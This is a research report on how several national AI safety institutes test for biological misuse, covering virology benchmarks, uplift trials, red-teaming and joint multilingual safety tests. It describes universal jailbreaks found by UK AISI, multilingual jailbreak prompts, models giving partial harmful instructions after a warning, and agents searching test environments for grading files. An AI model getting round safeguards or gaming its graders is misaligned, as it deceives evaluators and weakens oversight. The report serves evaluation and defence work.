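# How AI Safety Institutes in Japan, South Korea, Canada, Singapore and France Treat Biological Misuse

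## What testing for biological misuse involves

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI systems and advises on their risks. Britain and the United States founded the first two. Japan opened its institute in February 2024, Singapore in May 2024, Canada and South Korea in November 2024, and France created INESIA, its national institute for the evaluation and security of artificial intelligence, in January 2025. One risk these institutes may examine is biological misuse, the deliberate use of AI to help obtain, make, modify or release a harmful biological agent or toxin. Public evidence of what these five have done about it is uneven. Readers need to know what the testing requires in order to judge that evidence and to see whether an institute relied on its own biologists or on British and American help.

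Testers most want to measure uplift, which is how much better a person performs a task with an AI system than with other resources such as the internet. Nobody can measure uplift on a real weapon, so testers start from a threat model and gather indirect evidence from written questions, attacks on a model's safeguards, tasks for AI agents and, at far greater expense, trials with human participants.

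### Threat models and written questions

A threat model describes who might attempt an attack, what training and equipment they would have, and where an AI system could make a difference to them. The *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, published in August 2025 by the Center for Health Security, an American research centre, recommends that US CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) first rank the harmful outcomes, then identify the AI capabilities that would contribute to the worst of them, and only then design tests. This work requires microbiologists and experts on past weapons programmes. It usually requires security clearances too, since governments keep much of what they know about hostile groups secret. The threat model determines how to interpret later test scores. A system that helps a complete beginner may add nothing for a trained virologist, so the two cases need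 different tests.

Tests made of expert-written questions are the easiest to run. Specialists write and check a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks used to score models, and an engineer with ordinary access to a model can then run it quickly without a laboratory. The best-known example in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the American non-profit SecureBio developed. Its original form has 322 questions about troubleshooting in virology laboratories. In the multiple-response format, each question has four to ten statements, and an answer earns credit only if it picks out every correct statement and no incorrect one. Random guessing would succeed about once in sixteen tries with four statements and about once in a thousand with ten, so a low percentage can still be well above chance.

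SecureBio gave portions of the test to about three dozen experts, who averaged 22% and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports results on the same test for people without scientific training. These novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone, which is within the range of guesswork, and 27.7% when they could consult several leading models from mid-2025, which is above the experts' average. The group that answered the written questions had only ten people, though each worked through many of them. The latest models in spring 2026 scored 55% to 61% without human involvement, according to Hindustan Times, far above either group.

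SecureBio has since revised the test, and the July 2026 version has 279 questions, 107 of which need no images. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanied an American open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run), gives results for those text-only questions. Experts score 21.1% on them, and six open-weight models, including Beam, score between 50% and 56%. Any institute can therefore test such models without asking the developer.

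High scores of this kind are becoming less useful for distinguishing between models. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis by the American research group Epoch AI, describes most public multiple-choice tests in this area as saturated, though the virology test was an exception when Epoch wrote. On another SecureBio test, which covers work with dangerous human pathogens, all 13 open-weight models in Reflection AI's comparison beat the expert reference score of 31%.

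Refusals also make models difficult to test. When SecureBio examined an unreleased model for its developer, it noted that two earlier models, Opus 4 and GPT 5.4, refuse between 35% and 90% of the questions on two of its tests, yet do better than nearly every other model on the questions they answer. A tester who has only the public version of such a model cannot easily tell whether it could have answered the questions it refused. Pre-release access, in which a developer lets a government body test a model before the public can use it, is therefore valuable, especially if the developer also switches off some of the safeguards.

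### Attacks on safeguards, and tasks for agents

Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Red teamers test them by acting as attackers who try to make the system do harm. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a session at UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, where four AI experts sent a chatbot requests about a biological weapon and used their own algorithm when it refused. AI experts suit this task because getting past a filter is mostly a machine learning problem. A biologist then judges whether an answer that got through was accurate and dangerous or only sounded so. Red teamers also need access to the system as the public uses it, including its filters, and preferably the developer's consent.

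UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by December 2025, although they had become harder to find, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Universal jailbreaks are methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. Among the ordinary users Zhang and colleagues studied, 89.6% of those with AI access gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards.

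Counting a model's refusals on a fixed list of requests takes less work than red teaming. Reflection AI ran a SecureBio list of 398 requests that a model should refuse and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. Beam refused 64.6% of the harmful requests and answered 97.2% of the harmless ones, while ten of the 13 models refused 35.9% or less of the harmful requests. The list contains only single questions, so it doesn't test how a model responds to a persistent attacker who asks several. The results mean even less for open-weight models, whose capabilities matter more than their refusals because anyone who downloads them can try to train the refusals away.

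An AI agent is a model that works through a job in many steps with software tools. In an agent task, the tester asks it to complete a piece of computational biology rather than just answer questions. This takes engineers who can build a sealed computing environment and biologists who can specify what counts as a correct result. Reflection AI used two SecureBio sets of ten tasks each on the design of DNA sequences. Beam succeeded in 82.1% of its completed attempts on one set and earned an average score of 27.9% on the other, which was graded by a jury of three AI models. Nobody ordered any DNA or tried the designs in a laboratory, so the scores cover only work at a computer. Beam and a few competing models also searched the test environment for files that might reveal how the grading worked. They found nothing useful, but they might have in a carelessly built environment, and that would have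 made the score worthless.

### Trials with people

Only a trial with human participants and a comparison group without AI measures uplift directly. Some trials involve only desk work. In one, Reflection AI recruited 20 people without a scientific education and gave each of them five hours and one AI model to write a plan for reconstructing a known pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero, and one Kimi user earned about 85% of that group's points. The company concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, but the design can't support that conclusion because nobody in the trial worked with the internet alone. The company bought in expertise for the trial from a consultancy and two outside specialists who drew up the marking scheme.

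Laboratory trials are rarer and much more demanding. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public one in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to work in a fully equipped biosafety laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly gave 77 participants access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 access to the internet only. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content. Participants received safety training but no protocols or technical guidance. They worked on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence, and the main measure was completion of the three core tasks.

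Few institutes could run such a study alone, because it needs an ethics board's approval, payment for participants, staff who judge samples without knowing which group they came from, and advisers on biosecurity, virology and national security who can decide whether the results are safe to publish.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The trial could not rule out that the models helped, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, and at the much lower rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In cell culture, the task that most participants managed, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a gap just short of statistical significance. People with AI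 also got further in 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI lowered success) to 2.62.

### Why the written test and the laboratory disagree

Zhang and colleagues found that AI multiplied novices' score on written tasks by five. Hong and colleagues tested models of roughly the same generation in the laboratory and found that AI made no detectable difference to whether novices finished their tasks.

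Part of the gap appears before any lab work begins. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so much of the useful information a model can produce never reaches the user. Hong and colleagues suggest this is because experts write the test questions in expert vocabulary, whereas a beginner does not know what to ask and cannot recognise a wrong answer. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Participants who used the models more did no better in cell culture than those who used them less, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work to the model.

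Manual skill accounts for the rest of the gap. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from written instructions.

The test and the trial measure different things, so neither result invalidates the other. The Virology Capabilities Test measures what a model knows, which roughly limits how good its advice can be. The trial shows how much of that advice untrained people turned into finished work in one summer, using the models available then. Newer models and more practised users could narrow the gap between advice and finished work, and Hong and colleagues warn against taking their figures as a worst case. An institute that has only question scores should be as cautious about claiming that a model makes weapons easier to build as about dismissing a high score because of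 one underpowered trial.

### British and American work in biology

UK AISI does all of this. In a 2026 job advert, the institute described its chemical and biological team as a mix of machine learning researchers, software engineers, virologists, bacteriologists, behavioural scientists and biosecurity experts. The team studies both what models can do and how well safeguards work. In early 2025 the UK government narrowed the institute's focus to the most serious risks, dropping bias and freedom of speech, and tied it more closely to the national security community, which matters for threat models.

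UK AISI's findings are more worrying than those of the American trial. According to Transformer, the institute found that non-experts were almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus when they had AI than when they had only the internet, and it tested this capability in a real laboratory. The institute also reported from internal studies that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. This result does not directly contradict Hong and colleagues, who tested whether people with AI succeed more often than people without it, and Transformer mentions no comparison group for the British laboratory claim.

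The American work is easier to follow through its consultations and guidance. In late 2024, the body that is now US CAISI asked for outside advice on the safety of AI models for chemistry and biology. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, then released a second draft of a guide to managing misuse risk in general-purpose models. The request and the draft guide discuss methods and contain no test results. The Center for Health Security lists its responses to both.

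Britain has since added a second organisation. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (24 October 2026) announces an independent non-profit with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in computing and model credits, model access and technical support from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster. These tasks do not include testing models for misuse, so that work presumably stays with UK AISI. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports that the same package includes a further £120 million for UK AISI. The lab has only been announced, so there are no results to examine yet.

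### Five questions for each country

The other five governments can look very different depending on what one counts, especially next to the British institute. Five questions make the comparison fairer.

1. Does the institute's mandate or guidance name biology? Many official documents speak only of CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) risks, a heading that can hide how much of the work is biological, or whether any of it is.
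2. Has the institute published a biological test? Governments have good reasons to keep some results secret, so where none has turned up, the most an outsider can say is that no published evaluation was found.
3. Who on the staff has biological expertise? Engineers can run a borrowed question set. They cannot write one, or tell a dangerous answer from a wrong one.
4. Which models can the institute reach: open-weight models only, the public versions of commercial ones, or models before release?
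5. Who are its partners, and which side brings the biology?

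## What the five governments promised and tested together

In May 2024, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Singapore and France signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which warned that AI could help people obtain biological weapons. The statement came from the ministers of 27 countries and a representative of the European Union. Only two of the five countries had opened a safety institute by then.

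The ministers recognised that a model could pose a severe risk if it were able to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring, using or delivering chemical or biological weapons. Unlike the CBRN heading, this description leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons. It also covers only non-state actors, so it excludes AI assistance to a government's secret weapons programme. The ministers linked this risk to existing law, including the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention.

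They also planned to work with companies, civil society and universities on risk thresholds, the levels at which a model would pose a severe risk without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* overstated this commitment. The ministers promised only to look for thresholds and set none. Research for this report found no jointly agreed threshold for biological misuse. Without one, if a model scores 55% on a virology test, an institute has no common standard for deciding whether that is too high.

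The ministers also accepted a growing role in promoting outside evaluations of frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions", which does little to give the other governments access to American companies' models. They planned for their institutes to share test datasets "as appropriate" and to allow for different languages and cultures in their methods. Language, but not biology, became a main subject of the joint work that followed.

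### The Network and its pilot test

All five governments also signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which leaders issued a day before the ministers' statement. The Statement of Intent became the basis for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network), launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The ten founding members were the five governments' institutes or offices and those of Australia, Kenya, the European Commission, Britain and the United States.

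The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) sets out four areas of work: research, testing, shared approaches to interpreting tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. It refers to "potential global risks" but does not mention biology, weapons or CBRN. The omission is weak evidence of the Network's priorities, because the statement is about a page long and doesn't list any other specific hazard either. The Network's choice of tests is better evidence.

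The first test took place in October and November 2024, just before the launch. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led it, and their technical experts met weekly while other members gave advice. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), the three teams tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, on three public benchmarks: school mathematics problems, a reading-comprehension set that includes unanswerable questions, and a test of knowledge in fourteen languages.

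Singapore first measured 89.9% on the mathematics problems, while Britain measured 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The teams exchanged code and logs and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer from the model's output and how much text it let the model write while reasoning. Singapore's score rose to 96.2% after it aligned these settings. For reading comprehension, the teams deliberately wrote different prompts. Britain measured 73.3, Singapore 77.5, and the American team, which had spent extra time improving its instructions, 82.7. Only the American team ran the multilingual test, in which the model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili.

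The teams wanted to learn how to test together. Their tests didn't measure a danger, and they knew that two of the benchmarks were probably saturated. Singapore's correction still matters for biology, because it moved the score by 6.3 points without any change to the model. The six open-weight models that Reflection AI compared on text-only virology questions all scored within about six points of one another, so a similar error could reorder the whole list.

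### Ten languages and a missing weapons category

The Network presented its second test in Paris in February 2025. Singapore and Japan led the part on languages, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

The language strand tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. The testers used two open-weight models, Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2. They started with 699 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, and translated them into nine other languages, producing more than 6,000 new prompts. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Japan and Australia repeated them in Japanese and Mandarin to see whether a different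 computing set-up changed the results. Another AI model graded the responses, and each institute then had people check the grades in one to three languages.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), the full report, shows that the exercise left out weapons even though its main source of prompts covered them. Of the 699 prompts, 400 came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. One of AILuminate's 12 hazard categories is indiscriminate weapons, which includes biological ones. The Network took 100 prompts from each of four other categories: privacy, intellectual property, violent crimes and non-violent crimes. The other two datasets covered private or sensitive information and attempts to override a model's instructions, so they didn't test for weapons either. Vij and colleagues explain that they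 picked datasets for their reputation and their fit with the chosen harms, but their account of the test's scope gives no reason for choosing those harms.

Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, with results within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. Protection was weakest against jailbreaking and strongest for intellectual property. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, the models sometimes opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. A grader that checks only for a warning would miss this. Vij and colleagues concluded that people still need to check automated grades, especially in subtle cases. They tested each language in only one run and had few reviewers for most languages, so small differences between languages mean little.

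These findings are a reason to worry about biological safeguards outside English, but the tests did not measure those safeguards. Companies usually train a model to refuse weapons requests more firmly than, for example, requests for help with plagiarism, and that extra training may or may not carry over to Korean or Malay. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cites the Network's language work in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) and says that more research is needed on how cultural differences affect CBRN risks.

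The cybersecurity strand is evidence that the Network could handle a national security subject. Britain tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking tasks, and an internal benchmark of 13,000 prompts that France had developed. With ten attempts at each prompt, the French benchmark produced 130,000 samples. Japan and South Korea translated cybersecurity material into their languages, and Japan compared the model's performance in Japanese and English. No contribution in biology comparable to France's benchmark was found from any of the five governments.

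### Agents, fraud and hacking

The third test, published in July 2025 for a Network meeting in Vancouver, dealt with AI agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes two strands: Singapore led work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led work on cybersecurity. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) also names Japan as a leader of the exercise.

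*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains why the first strand covered fraud and data leaks. Criminals already used generative AI for fraud, such as writing phishing emails, and companies were starting to use agents as personal assistants and in customer service, where they handle private data. Few public tests for agents existed, so the participants adapted questions written for chatbots by turning requests for instructions into orders to carry out the task. They ended up with 79 tasks on fraud and 79 on data leaks, which they translated into eight languages. The agents worked with simulated tools, so nothing they did could affect the outside world.

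Singapore ran the main tests in this strand. France supplied some of the tasks, and France and South Korea ran variations with different settings. Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's judgements of the English results. Canada, France, Japan and South Korea translated material and reviewed the agents' behaviour in their languages.

Agents were much less safe than chatbots had been. They passed only about 40% of the English tasks, and neither model passed more than about 57% in any language. Some results in the earlier language test had reached about 99%, but the two tests used different models and tasks, so the gap is not an exact measurement. The two AI models that graded the agents disagreed with human reviewers in 23% and 28% of cases, and were too lenient in most languages.

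In the cybersecurity strand, Britain, Australia and the European Union's AI Office tested two open-weight models as agents on public hacking tasks. Canada and South Korea helped analyse the transcripts. Doubling the amount of text the agents could process on each task led to almost no extra successes. The testers also found faults in the simulated computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks the agents failed. The agents could still have solved these tasks another way, but the faults may have made them look less capable than they were.

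In a biological agent test, a faulty environment could hide a dangerous ability, and an unreliable AI grader could misjudge the result. Reflection AI's jury of models graded DNA designs, whereas the Network's graders judged whether an agent had behaved safely, so their error rates don't transfer directly. Those rates are still a good reason for a tester to have a biologist check a sample of the grades.

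The list of participants in the third test does not include the United States, although the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes that the country was represented at the Vancouver meeting. Australia and Canada led the other paper the Network published for the meeting, a research agenda on AI-generated content. After three joint tests, no published test had included a biological strand.

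### A new name and a guide to testing

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and stresses that public trust helps countries adopt AI. Britain became the Network's coordinator.

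The American standards agency, NIST, gives a more political account of the US role in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). It describes US CAISI as the Network's founder and says that CAISI's participation is meant to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. Neither government's announcement mentions biological weapons.

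The consensus that followed in February 2026 consists of eight principles for evaluations, set out in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should:

- define their objectives before they start
- describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work
- match the way they prompt a model to the purpose of the test
- check the quality of the results
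- report each evaluation separately
- make the main findings understandable to non-specialists
- state uncertainty and test under realistic conditions
- consider different languages and cultures

These principles would improve a biological evaluation as much as any other, but they don't commit anyone to running one. The members also left five questions open, two of which matter a great deal for biology. The first was whether evaluations should use risk models, which serve the same purpose as threat models in biological testing. Some participants pointed out that not every evaluation measures risk, which is true of a mathematics benchmark, but a virology test does measure it. The second was how much to publish when disclosing the methods might help someone reproduce a dangerous capability.

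Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first detailed guide, *Best Practice* (2026). It covers automated evaluations, in which software or another AI model grades the answers, and is written for outside evaluators who use existing tests. It does not cover red teaming, agent tasks, assessments that need subject experts, studies of human uplift, the design of new tests or the interpretation of results. These exclusions include most of the work for which an institute would need biologists, though the guide says the Network may cover these areas later. *Best Practice* mentions cyber misuse as a possible reason for testing a model, but not biology or CBRN.

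An institute could still use the guide to properly run a virology benchmark developed elsewhere. The guide recommends checking whether a benchmark is saturated and whether models may have seen its questions in training. Testers should try out prompts on one set of questions and report results only from another, so that they don't inflate the score by tuning prompts to the test. They should also record whether a model's safeguards were on and whether anyone tried to get around them. This matters in biology because some models refuse a large share of the questions. The guide says no robust method exists for avoiding unintended refusals and suggests reading the logs to spot them.

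Singapore, Canada and France each wrote an article to accompany this work. Singapore's is about testing complete AI systems rather than the models inside them, and France's is about what to prioritise when time, money and expertise are short. Only the Canadian article, on what evaluators should disclose, deals with CBRN directly. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the Network will next focus on practices for testing agents. It doesn't announce another joint test, and no published fourth test was found.

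### Why biology may have been left out

We found no public explanation for the absence of biology. A few reasons are plausible, and the documents support some better than others.

The best-documented explanation is the Network's interest in testing methods. The reports on all three tests focus more on methods than on findings about any particular model, and a saturated mathematics benchmark is good enough for comparing methods. This explains the pilot well, but it is less convincing for the later tests, which covered crime, fraud and hacking. The Network could have studied translation and grading just as well with prompts about weapons.

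Secrecy is another likely reason. In Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute warns that some CBRN datasets cannot safely be made public, because a good test may need detailed questions and answers about making weapons. The 2026 article gives general advice and doesn't discuss the earlier joint tests, so linking it to them is an inference. The inference is reasonable for the language test, because many people handled its prompts, which ended up in a public online repository.

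But secrecy can't be the whole explanation. The Canadian institute accepts that evaluators may share such data with vetted recipients who need it, and France had already let its partners use an internal cybersecurity benchmark. A list of requests a model should refuse also reveals far less than a set of correct answers. The Network could probably have used AILuminate's weapons prompts and kept the models' replies private. It would still have needed people to judge whether each reply was dangerous, in ten languages, and biologists to judge the hard cases.

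Unequal expertise may therefore also have mattered, although no Network document says so. Every member could supply speakers of its languages, but few were likely to have specialists in biological weapons available. The Canadian and South Korean institutes were brand new when the Network began, and INESIA did not yet exist. The cybersecurity work shows how a shortage of specialists can shape a joint project. Britain led both strands, and none of the five ran the main tests in the second. A biological strand would probably have depended even more on Britain and the United States.

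Governments may also prefer to do sensitive work with one trusted partner at a time. US CAISI, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, developed a chemistry benchmark with the American company Scale AI rather than through the Network. The benchmark has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, and Scale has run it on about 30 models. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the company withholds the data so that models can't learn the test in advance, which is a reason to limit access even among friendly governments. South Korea has also worked directly with American laboratories on CBRN risks. Governments could have kept a joint biological test secret for the same reasons, so the public record can't rule one out.

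## South Korea: CBRN workshops with American laboratories

South Korea's AI safety institute has taken part in two four-day workshops with American government scientists on how AI could help people obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Americans hosted the first in California in August 2025, and the Koreans hosted the second near Seoul in January 2026. The workshops are the clearest public evidence of the institute's work on biological misuse. The institute published a short report on each, listing the topics and participating organisations but giving no test results.

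The institute, known in English as Korea AISI, opened on 27 November 2024 within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a government-funded laboratory for computing and communications. It therefore had many engineers nearby but presumably few biologists. *AI Security Strategy and South Korea's Challenges*, an essay from about mid-2025 by two researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, put the staff at 14. The essay questioned whether so few people could study security risks in depth on top of their other duties. About 30 of the institute's researchers attended the January 2026 workshop, so the staff had roughly doubled by then.

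### The mandate and the risk list

Biology has a prominent place in Korea AISI's published mandate. In *AI Safety Assessment*, a web page about its testing work, the institute promises to define the AI risks that need intensive management at the national level. It gives two examples: models that could help someone develop, produce or acquire chemical or biological weapons, and models that could escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission.

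The institute labels both as "examples of global discussions". Its wording on weapons closely follows the statement ministers signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024, six months before the institute opened. The list is good evidence that the institute accepted biological misuse as part of its job, but much weaker evidence that anyone there had studied the threat independently.

Slides from Korea AISI (2025) divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malfunctions, malicious use and effects on society as a whole. They place CBRN under malicious use, along with fake content, manipulation of public opinion and cyberattacks. This scheme originated outside Korea. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of international experts, uses the same three groups, and Korea AISI staff later translated it into Korean.

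Korea AISI's *Organization*, a chart of the institute's sections and their tasks, lists no biology or CBRN unit. One section handles policy and international cooperation, another identifies risks and runs evaluations, and a third does basic research on AI safety. The policy section is responsible for national security risks, so a serious biological evaluation would require at least two sections to work together. The chart doesn't list individual staff, so the institute may still employ biologists within these sections.

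Korea AISI's *AI Safety Policy* also describes the national security work in broad terms. The institute undertakes to collect and analyse information about AI risks from a security perspective, assess how AI makes national infrastructure vulnerable, and develop countermeasures. Power grids and computer networks fit that description more easily than pathogens do.

### Livermore, August 2025

The first workshop ran from 25 to 28 August 2025 in Livermore, California. According to Korea AISI's *International Cooperation on CBRN AI Security Risks in Livermore* (2025), the US State Department supported it, and the participants came mainly from Korea AISI and two US Department of Energy laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Pacific Northwest. Lawrence Livermore is best known for designing nuclear weapons, but both laboratories also study chemical and biological threats. They could therefore offer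 both weapons knowledge and computing skill, which a new civilian institute would struggle to bring together.

The participants discussed how someone might exploit large language models in a chemical or biological attack and how to reduce that risk. They also covered evaluation methods, red teaming and benchmark design, and did practical exercises in red teaming and hacking. Experts from US CAISI and from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the American government, presented current analyses of threats and ways to counter them.

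Those threat analyses may have been the most useful thing the Koreans got from the workshops. The Americans could draw on decades of research into weapons programmes and hostile groups, but how much of it they shared isn't public.

Korea AISI describes almost no technical contribution at Livermore. It says it called for international cooperation and that the meeting confirmed South Korea's importance as a partner. The sessions included research on translation, which a Korean team could naturally have presented, but the institute doesn't identify the speakers. This suggests that the Korean team went mostly to learn.

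### Pangyo, January 2026

The two sides planned to meet again in South Korea on 10–13 November 2025, but the meeting took place on 26–29 January 2026, at Korea AISI's offices in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. Korea AISI's *AISI and American Experts Discuss AI Security in the CBRN Field* (2026) lists 11 American participants, from the State Department, the same two laboratories and US CAISI. The State Department convened the meeting, although the Koreans hosted it.

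The opening sessions examined how AI could help weapons spread, and the participants concentrated on biology because advances in AI and biotechnology together might increase the danger.

Specialists from Lawrence Livermore and Pacific Northwest led the sessions on laboratory science. They discussed how researchers are bringing AI into chemical and biological work, and used case studies to examine red teaming, benchmarks and dual-use research, which is legitimate research that could be misused. Participants also considered how to make evaluation a regular part of an institution's work. They wanted compatible evaluation methods and technical standards that institutes in different countries could share.

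The Koreans had much more to show than at Livermore. They introduced their approach to mapping AI risks, then presented research on three testing tools:

- tests of AI agents in sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments
- software that automatically generates prompts about CBRN subjects
- a platform for running benchmarks and red teaming on a large scale

The prompt generator is the only one of these tools that Korea AISI explicitly links to CBRN. Such software can produce many versions of the same request, which helps testers check whether a model that refuses one wording will answer another. It can also replace test questions that have appeared in models' training data. But a specialist still has to decide whether a generated request resembles anything a real attacker would ask, and to judge the model's reply. Korea AISI doesn't mention who does this, or what share of the prompts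 is about biology.

The sandbox work has a similar gap, because a biologist would have to set the tasks. South Korea had already helped check and translate agent tests on fraud and data leaks for the Network. That experience would help it run an agent test on biology, but would be much less useful in designing one.

Further sessions at Pangyo covered uplift, the detection of jailbreaks and deepfakes, and what the institute calls "multilingual counter-censorship benchmarking". The institute doesn't define the term or say which side presented the work. The Korean wording refers to evading censorship, so the benchmark probably measures whether people can get around a model's restrictions by switching languages. The subject had already come up at Livermore. If the work includes requests about weapons, it would help fill the gap left by the Network's ten-language test.

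The participants also visited ETRI and the Agency for Defense Development, the state body that develops South Korea's military technology. Experts led discussions on CBRN red teaming and defence-related AI research. The visit suggests that some of the specialist knowledge the institute needs may exist elsewhere in the government. But one visit doesn't establish a working partnership, and Korea AISI announced no joint project with the agency.

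After the workshop, the institute promised to keep working closely with the State Department and the American laboratories on evaluating and reducing CBRN risks. It gave no date for a third meeting and announced no joint evaluation.

### The AI Risk Map

Korea AISI's second American partnership, with the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST), also concerned the risk mapping that the Koreans introduced at Pangyo. The two organisations began discussing Korea AISI's planned AI Risk Map in July 2025. That November, a Korean delegation presented its progress on the map in Washington and proposed that the two organisations map AI risks to national security together. IST's *Putting Research into Policy Action* (2025) explains that the map organises risks by cause, stage and actor so that governments and companies can design prevention and oversight for each kind of risk.

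IST wrote in December 2025 that Korea AISI would release the map soon. No published version was found, so how it classifies biological risk remains unknown. The three-part scheme in Korea AISI's 2025 slides is separate from the map and may treat CBRN differently.

How well the planned structure would suit biology depends on what "stages" means. If the stages are the training, release and use of an AI system, the map would help a regulator decide when to intervene and with whom. A biological threat model instead needs to set out the steps an attacker must complete and the skills each step requires. A map could include both, and the proposed work with IST on national security would be an obvious opportunity to add the attacker's steps and skills.

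Classifying risks has been a priority for the institute from the beginning. In January 2025, less than two months after it opened, its director, Kim Myung-joo, told Asia Business Daily that it would develop a risk management system with LG and other Korean companies. These companies know their own models well but are less likely to have expertise in biological weapons.

### Forty-two models, none before release

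Outside the workshops, Korea AISI has tested many models. Its first safety evaluation of a Korean model covered Kanana Essence 1.5, a multimodal model from the internet company Kakao. The institute used its own evaluation tools, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise*. MLex's summary doesn't mention biology or CBRN, so the evaluation may or may not have included questions on these subjects.

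By early August 2026, the institute had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models, all after release. The newspaper Money Today reported these figures, which came from the science ministry, in *Can't verify safety before launch?*. Some of the evaluations dealt with offensive hacking. The article doesn't mention biological tests, and the total doesn't show how deeply the institute examined each model.

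The ministry defended the institute by pointing out that it publishes results, citing Kanana as its example of South Korea's openness. It claimed that government bodies rarely publish evaluations of commercial models, that Britain had done so only in two joint projects with the United States, and that Japan, Singapore, Canada and France had not done so at all. But Money Today itself describes a published British test of an OpenAI model on a simulated company network, so the ministry's count was either incomplete or based on a narrow definition. The published results for one Korean model also reveal little about the other 41.

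Testing models only after release is a particular handicap in biology. Korea AISI tests closed commercial models with their public safeguards on, so refusals hide part of what those models can do. Testers also discover a dangerous ability only when attackers can already use it. American and British testers receive some models earlier, under arrangements with the developers.

The institute's director has since said that getting access to models is a problem it still has to solve. In *AI Risk Is Only Beginning*, an interview with Kim Dong-won (2026) published by ZDNet Korea on 19 November, he said companies don't invite the institute to test a model just because it wants to. He wants to obtain access through diplomacy and new rules while the institute improves its testing skills.

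In the same interview, the director said that the institute had assessed models in a government programme to develop Korean foundation models, and had helped with assessments before Kakao and the National Assembly put AI to use. This may be consistent with the ministry's figures, since an organisation can have a system checked before adopting it even if the underlying model is already public, and the interview took place three months after the ministry gave those figures. The director's account suggests that the institute gets cooperation more easily in South Korea than from the American companies that make most of the leading models.

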